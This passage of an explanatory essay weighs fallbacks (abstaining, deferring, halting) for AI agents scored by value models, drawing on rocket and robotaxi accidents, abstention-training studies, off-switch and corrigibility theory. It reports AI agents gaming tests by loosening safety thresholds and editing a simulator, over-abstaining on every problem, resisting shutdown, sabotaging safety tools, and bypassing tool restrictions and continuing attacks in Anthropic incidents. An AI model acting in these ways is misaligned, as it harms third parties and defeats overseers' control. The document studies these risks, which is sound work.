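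## Is the fallback safe, and what does it cost?

A company that stops relying on a doubtful score has to rely on the fallback instead. The arguments for abstaining, deferring and halting are strong only if dropping a plan, asking someone or stopping the agent does little harm. In three accidents, involving a rocket and driverless cars, a cautious response that the designers had provided caused harm. These accidents show how that assumption can fail, but not how often a value model's fallback would go wrong.

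### A rocket with nowhere to stop

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on June 4, 1996, had two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one in use and one as a backup. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, both shut down within about 0.05 seconds of each other. The rocket swerved and began to break up roughly two seconds later.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the shutdown to a number that was too large for its 16-bit format, whose maximum is 32,767. The number came from a routine that aligned the units before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for a while after liftoff so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could resume without 45 minutes or more of realignment. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Engineers kept the routine on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed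 five times as fast, and the higher speed pushed the number past that maximum.

As its specification required, the software then reported the failure, stored a record and shut down the processor. Restarting wasn't feasible because a unit can't easily recalculate a rocket's orientation in flight. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

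Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, since the spare would probably still work, but the spare was useless against a design error that both units shared. Stopping a component doesn't stop the system that depends on it, and a rocket in flight can't stop safely. The company could make a similar mistake if its reward model returned 0 to mark a response as unscored. A training program that treated the 0 as an ordinary score would rank that response above every response with a negative score.

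The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best-effort data, which supports extrapolating, at least for guidance units. Both of the rocket's guidance units were otherwise working, and the faulty number wasn't needed for steering, so their estimates would probably have been good. But a value model's doubtful number is the score itself, so sending it with a warning helps only if the receiving system treats such scores differently.

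### Too many cars asking for help

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer.

This worked well for the first few hours. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that operated in the affected area at some point made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some stops had other causes, such as traffic, and more than 96% of the 1,593 ended with the car driving on by itself.

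SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says in its account of a public hearing that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

The cars could evidently handle most dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 that day, and the confirmation rules dated from the early days of the service, when the company wanted to be especially careful. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, so clearing one might have required moving another first.

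How long an agent waits for help depends on how many others are asking at the same time. Suppose the company runs 200 maintenance agents, and one administrator can answer 12 questions an hour. If each agent asks a question about once in 40 hours, five questions arrive each hour and the administrator easily keeps up. Then an upgrade changes the database software, every plan looks unfamiliar, and each agent asks once an hour. The backlog grows by 188 questions an hour, so an agent that asks at the end of the first hour waits almost 16 hours, far longer than the average wait before the upgrade would suggest.

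### A maneuver that dragged a pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet, according to a law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator. She was injured but survived.

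Pulling over was a fallback. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over and staying put, partly based on where the impact had occurred. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, summarized by Carrier Management (2024), found that the car had also failed to detect the woman's location and had determined its own incorrectly. According to Cruise, the car would have stayed stationary with a software update.

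A fallback can be an action with its own risks, and the system may have to choose it when it has misread the situation. A rule of "always stay put" would have helped in this case, but during the power failure, cars that stayed put were the problem.

The company could face the same difficulty if its system responded to every halt by restoring last night's copy of the database. That would help if the agent had just damaged the orders table. But if the value model had flagged an odd, harmless plan, the restore would erase a day's orders.

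### When abstaining pays too well

Designers chose the fallbacks in these accidents. A language model can also learn when to fall back, if training rewards it for saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) from answering. This is greater than 0 when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Under Chow's rule with no penalty for falling back, the model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when λ is 1, 80% when λ is 4, and about 99% when λ is 100.

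Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong, even when the penalty was 100. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would average −9.1 at that penalty, while one that abstained on every question would score 0. Newer models may respond better to such instructions.

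Training with the penalty had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. This is roughly what a designer would want. With a penalty of 10, the model temporarily abstained on 97% of easy puzzles before the rate fell to 10%. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on every puzzle.

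In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) calculated the penalty at which such a collapse should begin. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70.1% of grade-school math problems right when it answered, so answering and abstaining would have the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model with penalties above and below that value.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems on which the trained model abstained |
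|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those problems would have earned a reward of 1 nearly every time, so the threshold for a single problem can't explain the refusals. A likely explanation is that training on one problem also shifts the choice between answering and abstaining on others. At a penalty of 9.4, an answer initially lost about 2.1 on average, which pushed the model toward abstaining on all problems. Once every response in a GRPO group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero, so the reward can no longer push the model back toward answering.

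The run at 2.9 escaped because accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, while the model was still answering. At 9.4, accuracy rose only to 77% and 80%, below the required 90%.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on medical exam questions. They fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, a. If p is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a) / 2. Before training, and without the option to abstain, their 2-billion-parameter model was right 46.8% of the time and their 4-billion-parameter model 67.5%.

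| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Smaller model abstains | Larger model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The smaller model stopped answering most questions once the required accuracy was above its average accuracy. The larger model's average was always above the requirement, and it never stopped answering completely. The test set had only about 100 questions, and all the models in these training experiments were small, but the same pattern appeared in both studies.

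This is a problem for designers who want the reward to reflect the real stakes. If losing the orders table is 1,000 times as bad as a faster website is good, the agent should be at least 99.9% sure before it deletes anything. But an agent that is right 90% of the time and trains with a penalty of 1,000 may learn to decline every job, including the ones it always does well. A pessimistic value model could have the same effect if it scored a refusal at 0 and most attempts well below that. Designers can more safely apply the full penalty at the gate, because the gate doesn't train the agent.

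### Half-finished work

The harm from halting also depends on when it happens. Stopping the database agent while it is still copying the orders table wastes only some disk space. Stopping it during the switch to the new table splits the orders between the two tables, and the problem grows until someone merges them. Halting after the deletion can't restore the table.

The value model should therefore judge the whole plan before the agent starts, and the system should check again before any step that is hard to undo. Between those checks, finishing the current step may be safer than stopping immediately. A designer can mark points where the task can safely pause and let the agent continue to the next one, unless the current step is itself dangerous. Launch teams do something similar when they hold a countdown, which they can't do after liftoff.

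### Ignored alarms and deliberate ones

A fallback that relies on human review works only if people pay attention. In the earlier example of a detector for rare unfamiliar inputs, only 16% of the flags were correct. An administrator who sees that many false alarms may start approving flags without examining them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If the administrator examines only one flag in five, only 19% of unfamiliar inputs get a proper review, even if the detector catches 95% of them. Hasty approvals can also do lasting harm, because the company may add them to the value model's training data as if they were careful judgments.

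Attackers can exploit the same weakness. They can stop the agent by making an input look unfamiliar, which is usually easier than tricking the value model into approving a bad plan. If the agent reads customers' support messages, anyone who can send one could fill it with strange text. If the system halts at every unfamiliar input, outsiders could stop it whenever they liked, and how much work the fallback disrupts would depend on how often they did.

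Deferring has a different weakness. An attacker could send hundreds of odd but harmless requests, wait until the administrator was approving them without reading, and then send a harmful one. Extrapolating avoids both attacks, but the agent may then choose plans that score higher than they deserve.

### Making the fallback cheaper

Defenders of caution can answer many of these objections with better design. The most useful change is often to make the action reversible. For example, the agent could rename the old orders table and keep it for a month instead of deleting it, which takes little more than disk space. In the earlier calculation that assumed the fallback had no drawbacks, making the mistake reversible raised the tolerable error rate about 200-fold. This approach doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or publishing a password.

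Designers can also arrange fallbacks in stages, starting with those that use the fewest resources. The agent might look for another plan, then consult a stronger model, then ask the administrator, and halt only if all of these fail. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a chain of five models trained with penalties from 10 down to 0 on logic puzzles. When one model abstained, the puzzle went to a less cautious one. The chain solved 88.1% of the puzzles and used an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

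The last model in that chain was trained without a penalty and almost always answered, so the hardest puzzles went to the model most likely to guess. Guessing is fine for puzzles, but a chain that decides about the orders table should end with a person or with no action. Mohamadi and colleagues also reran one model whenever it abstained, which raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Retrying can't work with an ordinary reward model, which returns the same score every time. It is also risky for dangerous actions, because a model that abstains on a bad plan nine times may approve it on the tenth.

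Limits on requests help with surges and attacks. The company could cap the number of questions from each agent and the number that any one customer's messages can trigger, but it still has to decide what happens above the cap. If the system approves the extra plans, an attacker can use up the allowance and then send a harmful plan. If the system halts, an attacker can again shut it down, this time by exceeding the cap. Extra requests should therefore trigger a fallback that is safe without anyone's answer, such as leaving the tables alone. The simple controller in the Simplex architecture serves this purpose.

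After the power failure, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so its cars need to ask less often. Similarly, the administrator could answer one question about the new database software instead of 200. That would remove the backlog, but a wrong answer would affect all 200 agents.

For rewarded abstention, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest making it easy for attempts to earn a reward at first, then tightening the terms once the model has improved. They tested this on logic problems where the model could either claim without proof that a statement followed from given facts or try to show that it didn't. The unproved claim always earned some reward, even when it was wrong, while an attempt earned more but only if a checker accepted it. A model trained on strict terms from the start soon gave the honest verdict on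 only 4–15% of the problems where the claim was wrong. When the model first went through a phase that rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, it stayed at 67% or more on the same strict terms. They did not test the schedule on abstention, where it would mean starting with a small penalty for wrong answers and raising it later. But they cite other researchers who have trained abstention in stages. One method, KARL, separates exploration from calibrating abstention, because a fixed reward had locked in too much abstention early on.

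Fallbacks also need their own tests, because they run so rarely that a fault can stay hidden for years. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the guidance fault, but the project had left the real guidance units out of its full simulations. The company can test its fallback on a copy of its database by stopping the agent at every step of the plan and sending the administrator 200 questions at once.

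## How greater capability changes the answer

A fallback that suits today's maintenance agent may not suit a far more capable one. A better agent would write better database plans, but it would also find more plans that the value model scores too highly. The company could manage this problem if its value model improved as fast as the agent. Researchers disagree about whether that will happen, and how far anyone can trust a score on an unfamiliar plan depends largely on whether it does.

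### When incompetence is safer

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when a very capable agent maximizes a proxy reward that its designers fixed in advance. It focuses on consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. A designer can use such an objective to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent is also free to use extreme methods.

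A thought experiment compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. An untrained neural network controls the first, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximizes a score from another untrained network. It would use its greater competence to rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score highest, and the result would probably be a catastrophe.

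A more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. Because every shutdown lowers its score, the agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. This in effect removes the grid's own ability to halt and could lead to a huge blackout. Designers could correct this reward once they saw the problem, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

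### How much information a safe score needs

Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to maximize it safely:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × KL(V ‖ b)

- I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy reward r̂ contains about the true reward r\*.
- V is the safety threshold. An average true reward below V counts as a catastrophe.
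- b is the baseline, roughly the average true reward when the agent maximizes a score chosen without any information about what people want. It includes half a standard deviation as a margin.
- p is the attainability: the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.

The KL term compares two coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one with probability b. For V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, it is

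0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

To see where the multiplication comes from, imagine a million groups of outcomes, where only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in a typical group. That takes about 2.33 bits of information per group, and information about one group doesn't help with the others.

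This is a manageable amount of information, about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs take up. A comparison with two possible answers provides at most one bit, so a designer who started with no information about what people value would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, more than eight times the number in the largest dataset in the *RewardUQ* study. But the text a language model learns from also contains a great deal of this information, which counts toward the total.

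| Baseline b | Attainability p | Least information | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a billion | One in a million | 14 million bits | 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 0.3 gigabytes |
| One in a billion | One in a billion | 14 billion bits | 1.7 gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues estimate a far larger figure, millions or billions of terabytes. In their coding example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. They multiply that size by the millions or billions of outcomes the proxy would need to cover. But the KL term measures the information needed to find a safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe one. With V = 0.5, the term reaches one terabyte only if the baseline is about one in 2 to the power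 of 16 trillion.

Safe outcomes could be that rare in one sense, since nearly all terabyte-long strings of data are noise and only a tiny fraction are ordinary logs. But a short rule, such as "the logs should look like ordinary logs", would exclude all the noise at once. The theorem doesn't allow for such a rule, because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent.

### If one lesson covers many outcomes

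People who favor extrapolation reject that assumption. A value model that learns why it is bad to destroy the only copy of a company's records has learned something about a vast number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues consider this objection in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and different groups have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that p would still be tiny because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none, so grouping doesn't raise p.

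That argument is much weaker for broad groups of outcomes, such as all those in which the orders survive. No agent can choose exactly which log messages will appear over the next year, so each complete record is almost impossible to reach, but most competent agents could reach some outcome in which the orders survive. If p for such a group is 0.5, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to less than five. Real values don't divide outcomes so neatly, since an agent could preserve the orders and also publish the customers' passwords.

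The theorem is therefore a strong warning about value models that have to learn case by case, but it doesn't show that value models have to learn that way. Even a low minimum wouldn't make extrapolation safe, because a value model can contain far more than the minimum and still have errors that a policy can exploit, as the experiments on overoptimization showed.

### Less capability or more learning

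Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capability as one remedy. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure together do better than an uninformed policy, a result they call Goldilocks' law. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. In practice, a developer might limit the pressure by using a KL penalty or stopping training early. The proof doesn't specify how much pressure is right, and a weaker agent is also less useful.

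The other remedy is to keep learning what people want. The theorem applies to a proxy that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. An agent that keeps learning could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, receive corrections from people watching it work, and infer preferences from its surroundings. Asking is a form of deferring, so the theorem is a reason for very capable agents to defer rather than extrapolate. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continued learning would prevent a catastrophe. Many systems stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximize a score while people use them, so they also leave open whether their worry applies to such systems.

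### Skills that carry over without the goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even if every score in training was right. In goal misgeneralization, the policy's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. The standard CoinRun agent, for example, was trained on a correct reward but learned to go right instead of to get the coin. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles. A less skilled agent would have got stuck early, and nobody would have learned what goal it had.

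Some researchers expect this problem to get worse as models become more capable, because training keeps improving a model's general skills, while its goal only has to fit the situations scored during training.

Better scores on the original levels could not have distinguished between the two goals. A value model that checks the agent's behavior at run time might help by giving a low score when the agent leaves the coin behind, provided that the goal it learned generalized better than the agent's.

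Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that a model's grasp of human values would usually keep up as its capabilities grow. Reward models are often small additions to a language model, which suggests that judging is easy once the model understands the world. People discuss their values constantly, so a language model has plenty of text to learn them from. Judging also tends to be easier than doing. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can make it happen. A value model that is unsure can assume the worst and usually do fine, while an agent pursuing a goal has to handle uncertainty much more precisely.

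The last argument supports abstaining more than extrapolating, and it works only if the value model can detect its own uncertainty. The others are more convincing for outcomes than for plans. Almost any language model can rate losing a company's orders as bad. But scoring the deletion plan correctly also requires predicting that the billing program still reads the old table, which may be as hard as writing the plan. A more capable value model should predict this better, and GPT-5's large lead over the open reward models on refusals is consistent with this.

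Millidge also concedes that a policy may find flaws in a reward model if it is much more powerful than the reward model and optimizes directly against it without restraint. Current systems typically have this gap in power. A developer who makes the policy more capable but leaves the value model unchanged therefore has little reason to rely on Millidge's argument.

Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail, but its 2026 case studies describe new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code. The November 2025 experiment on reward hacking is more worrying. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained on real coding environments began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. What a model learns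 about values can evidently spread far beyond its training tasks, which helps only if it learned the right values.

### The off-switch game

If nobody can be sure an agent has the right goal, it would help if the agent had its own reason to accept correction. Ordinary goals tend to give it a reason to resist correction instead. An agent that has to fetch coffee can't do it after someone switches it off, so it is more likely to succeed if it keeps people from reaching the switch.

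*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that tries to maximize what a person values but is uncertain what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect judge, who would allow the action only when it was good, is worth 6 (0.6 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational judge is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

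Now suppose the judge is wrong a fraction e of the time, whether the action is good or bad. With p as the agent's probability that the action is good, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). For any p above 0.5, deferring is better only when

e < 1 − p

so the judge has to be wrong less often than the agent expects to be.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring stops paying when the judge errs |
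|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% of the time |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can determine what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the toddler shouldn't have an off switch. As agents become more capable, more adults could end up in the toddler's position.

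As an agent becomes more capable, deferring stays worthwhile for much longer when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. If success is worth 1 and losing the orders is worth -1,000, an agent that is 99.95% sure of its plan should still defer to an administrator who is wrong up to a third of the time. But the agent has to know that the loss is that large, because if its value model put the loss at 1, it would see almost no reason to ask.

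Designers could deliberately make the agent less sure of itself. This strengthens its incentive to defer, but past a certain point it also makes the agent less useful. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, and more capable agents generally have more.

### An error in what the agent is unsure about

The result depends on the agent being uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error can make harm look like benefit. The agent has a faulty reward function 10% of the time. Half of those times, the risky action is worth −50 to the person, but the faulty agent expects a large gain from it whatever the person says. These cases, 5% of the total, contribute −2.5 to the average result. The person can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative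 whatever orders they give.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and shut down any agent that ignores the order. The average result is then 0.9, but it becomes negative again if the agent can avoid the situations where the command works.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down creates a different problem, since an agent that is working properly will shut itself down to get the reward. Designers can instead try to make the agent indifferent by giving it the same reward for shutting down as for continuing. But in one version, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the shutdown switch makes the agent avoid it.

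Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, and calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The Simplex architecture follows the same principle. A short program that blocks the deletion of data that has no tested backup does not depend on the agent being uncertain.

### When the agent has learned enough

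Even without a programming error, an agent can lose its incentive to defer. It learns more about what the company wants from each decision the administrator makes. As its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.999, the error rate it will tolerate in the administrator falls from 40% to 0.1%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to obey them. An agent that foresees this may resist shutdown before that point, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

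This is harmless if the agent ends up with the right values, but dangerous if it becomes certain of the wrong ones. In his account of the dispute, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. Because it is unsure only about the color, it has a reason to listen to people about that, but none to listen when they object to paperclips.

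Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not learn people's actual preferences.

If alarmed people rush to switch off an agent that was almost certain they would approve, it should suspect that the true goal is missing from its list of possibilities. A good reasoner might well stop at that point, but only if it has kept some probability for "none of the above" and has a reason to think that stopping is good under a goal it can't describe. Nobody should rely on a learned agent having both.

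A separate gate partly avoids the problem, but a sufficiently capable policy may learn to avoid being flagged. The gate then has to improve as the policy does, just like the value model.

### Judges who understand less than the agent

A deferred plan also needs a judge who can assess it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address the problem that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. They propose modeling what the evaluator believes about the system's behavior and using that to interpret the feedback. Suppose the administrator approves the deletion plan because they believe last night's backup worked. The approval then shows that the company would accept deleting the table with a working backup, and it should not be recorded as approval of deleting the table without one. This could make a weaker judge's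 verdicts much more useful, but someone has to find out what the judge believed.

An administrator who knows less than the agent can still be useful. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of a plan, the administrator is wrong 10% of the time, and a plan is again worth +10 or −10. By the agent's estimate, acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5. But if the agent is right only 60% of the time on plans this unfamiliar, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5. So the agent's general skill matters less than whether its confidence is accurate on unfamiliar plans, which is hard to check.

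### Working around a restriction

Recent incidents give some idea of what capable agents do when they reach a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade limits in its page-fetching tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

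Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic says the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

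The more serious incidents happened in security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off, so the share of runs is weak evidence about ordinary use. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in the July incidents, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

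In its analysis of the earlier incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still continued the attack. Detectors aren't meant to fix this kind of failure, in which the model recognizes the danger signs and doesn't stop. In some cases, though, the models did try to stop the task.

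This behavior shows that designers can't count on a capable agent to halt by itself, even when it has reason to, though it doesn't show that a faulty reward model was the cause. Anthropic has since added a way to halt the model from outside. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic, but the protection doesn't depend on the classifier.

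### When most of the good plans are unfamiliar

The strongest objection to halting is that a very capable agent is valuable mainly for plans that nobody else has thought of. If the company stopped the agent at every unfamiliar plan, the agent could do only routine work that a cheaper one could handle.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends training on a wider range of situations, which would help because fewer plans would then be unfamiliar. But a more capable agent will keep producing new kinds of plans.

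It is better to halt a plan because of what it could destroy than because it is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 plans a week, 800 of them unfamiliar. An administrator who can review 12 an hour would need about 67 hours to review the 800. If only 50 of them include a step that is hard to undo, reviewing those takes about four hours. The other 750 can run on a copy of the database or with the old tables kept as a backup. A more capable agent makes this easier because it can build the copy, test the backup and rewrite a drastic plan as a series of reversible steps.

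This rule has a weakness that grows as agents become more capable. A checker that looks at one step at a time would approve the grid agent's changes to the safety thresholds because they were easy to reverse, even though they could cause a blackout that was hard to reverse. The company would have to restrict what the agent can reach as well as which commands it can run. Even then, nobody could safely try out some valuable plans on a small scale, and for those the company would have to accept either the delay or the risk.

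The table compares the worst failures of the four responses when the agent is very capable. Abstaining, deferring and halting all fail in the same way as extrapolating if the detector misses a bad plan.

| Response | Worst failure | Who notices | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate | The agent finds a disastrous plan with a high score and carries it out | Probably nobody until the damage appears | Only if the action itself is reversible |
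| Abstain | The system keeps dropping the best new plans | Nobody, unless someone reviews a sample of them | Usually, by adopting a dropped plan later, though the lost time is gone |
| Defer | The judge approves a harmful plan without understanding it | The judge sees the plan but not the mistake | Only if the action is reversible; the wrong verdict may also enter the training data |
| Halt | The agent stops partway through something that can't safely wait, or stops so often that it is useless | Everyone who depends on it, and the operator if there is an alert | Usually, by restarting, but not any harm done while it was stopped |
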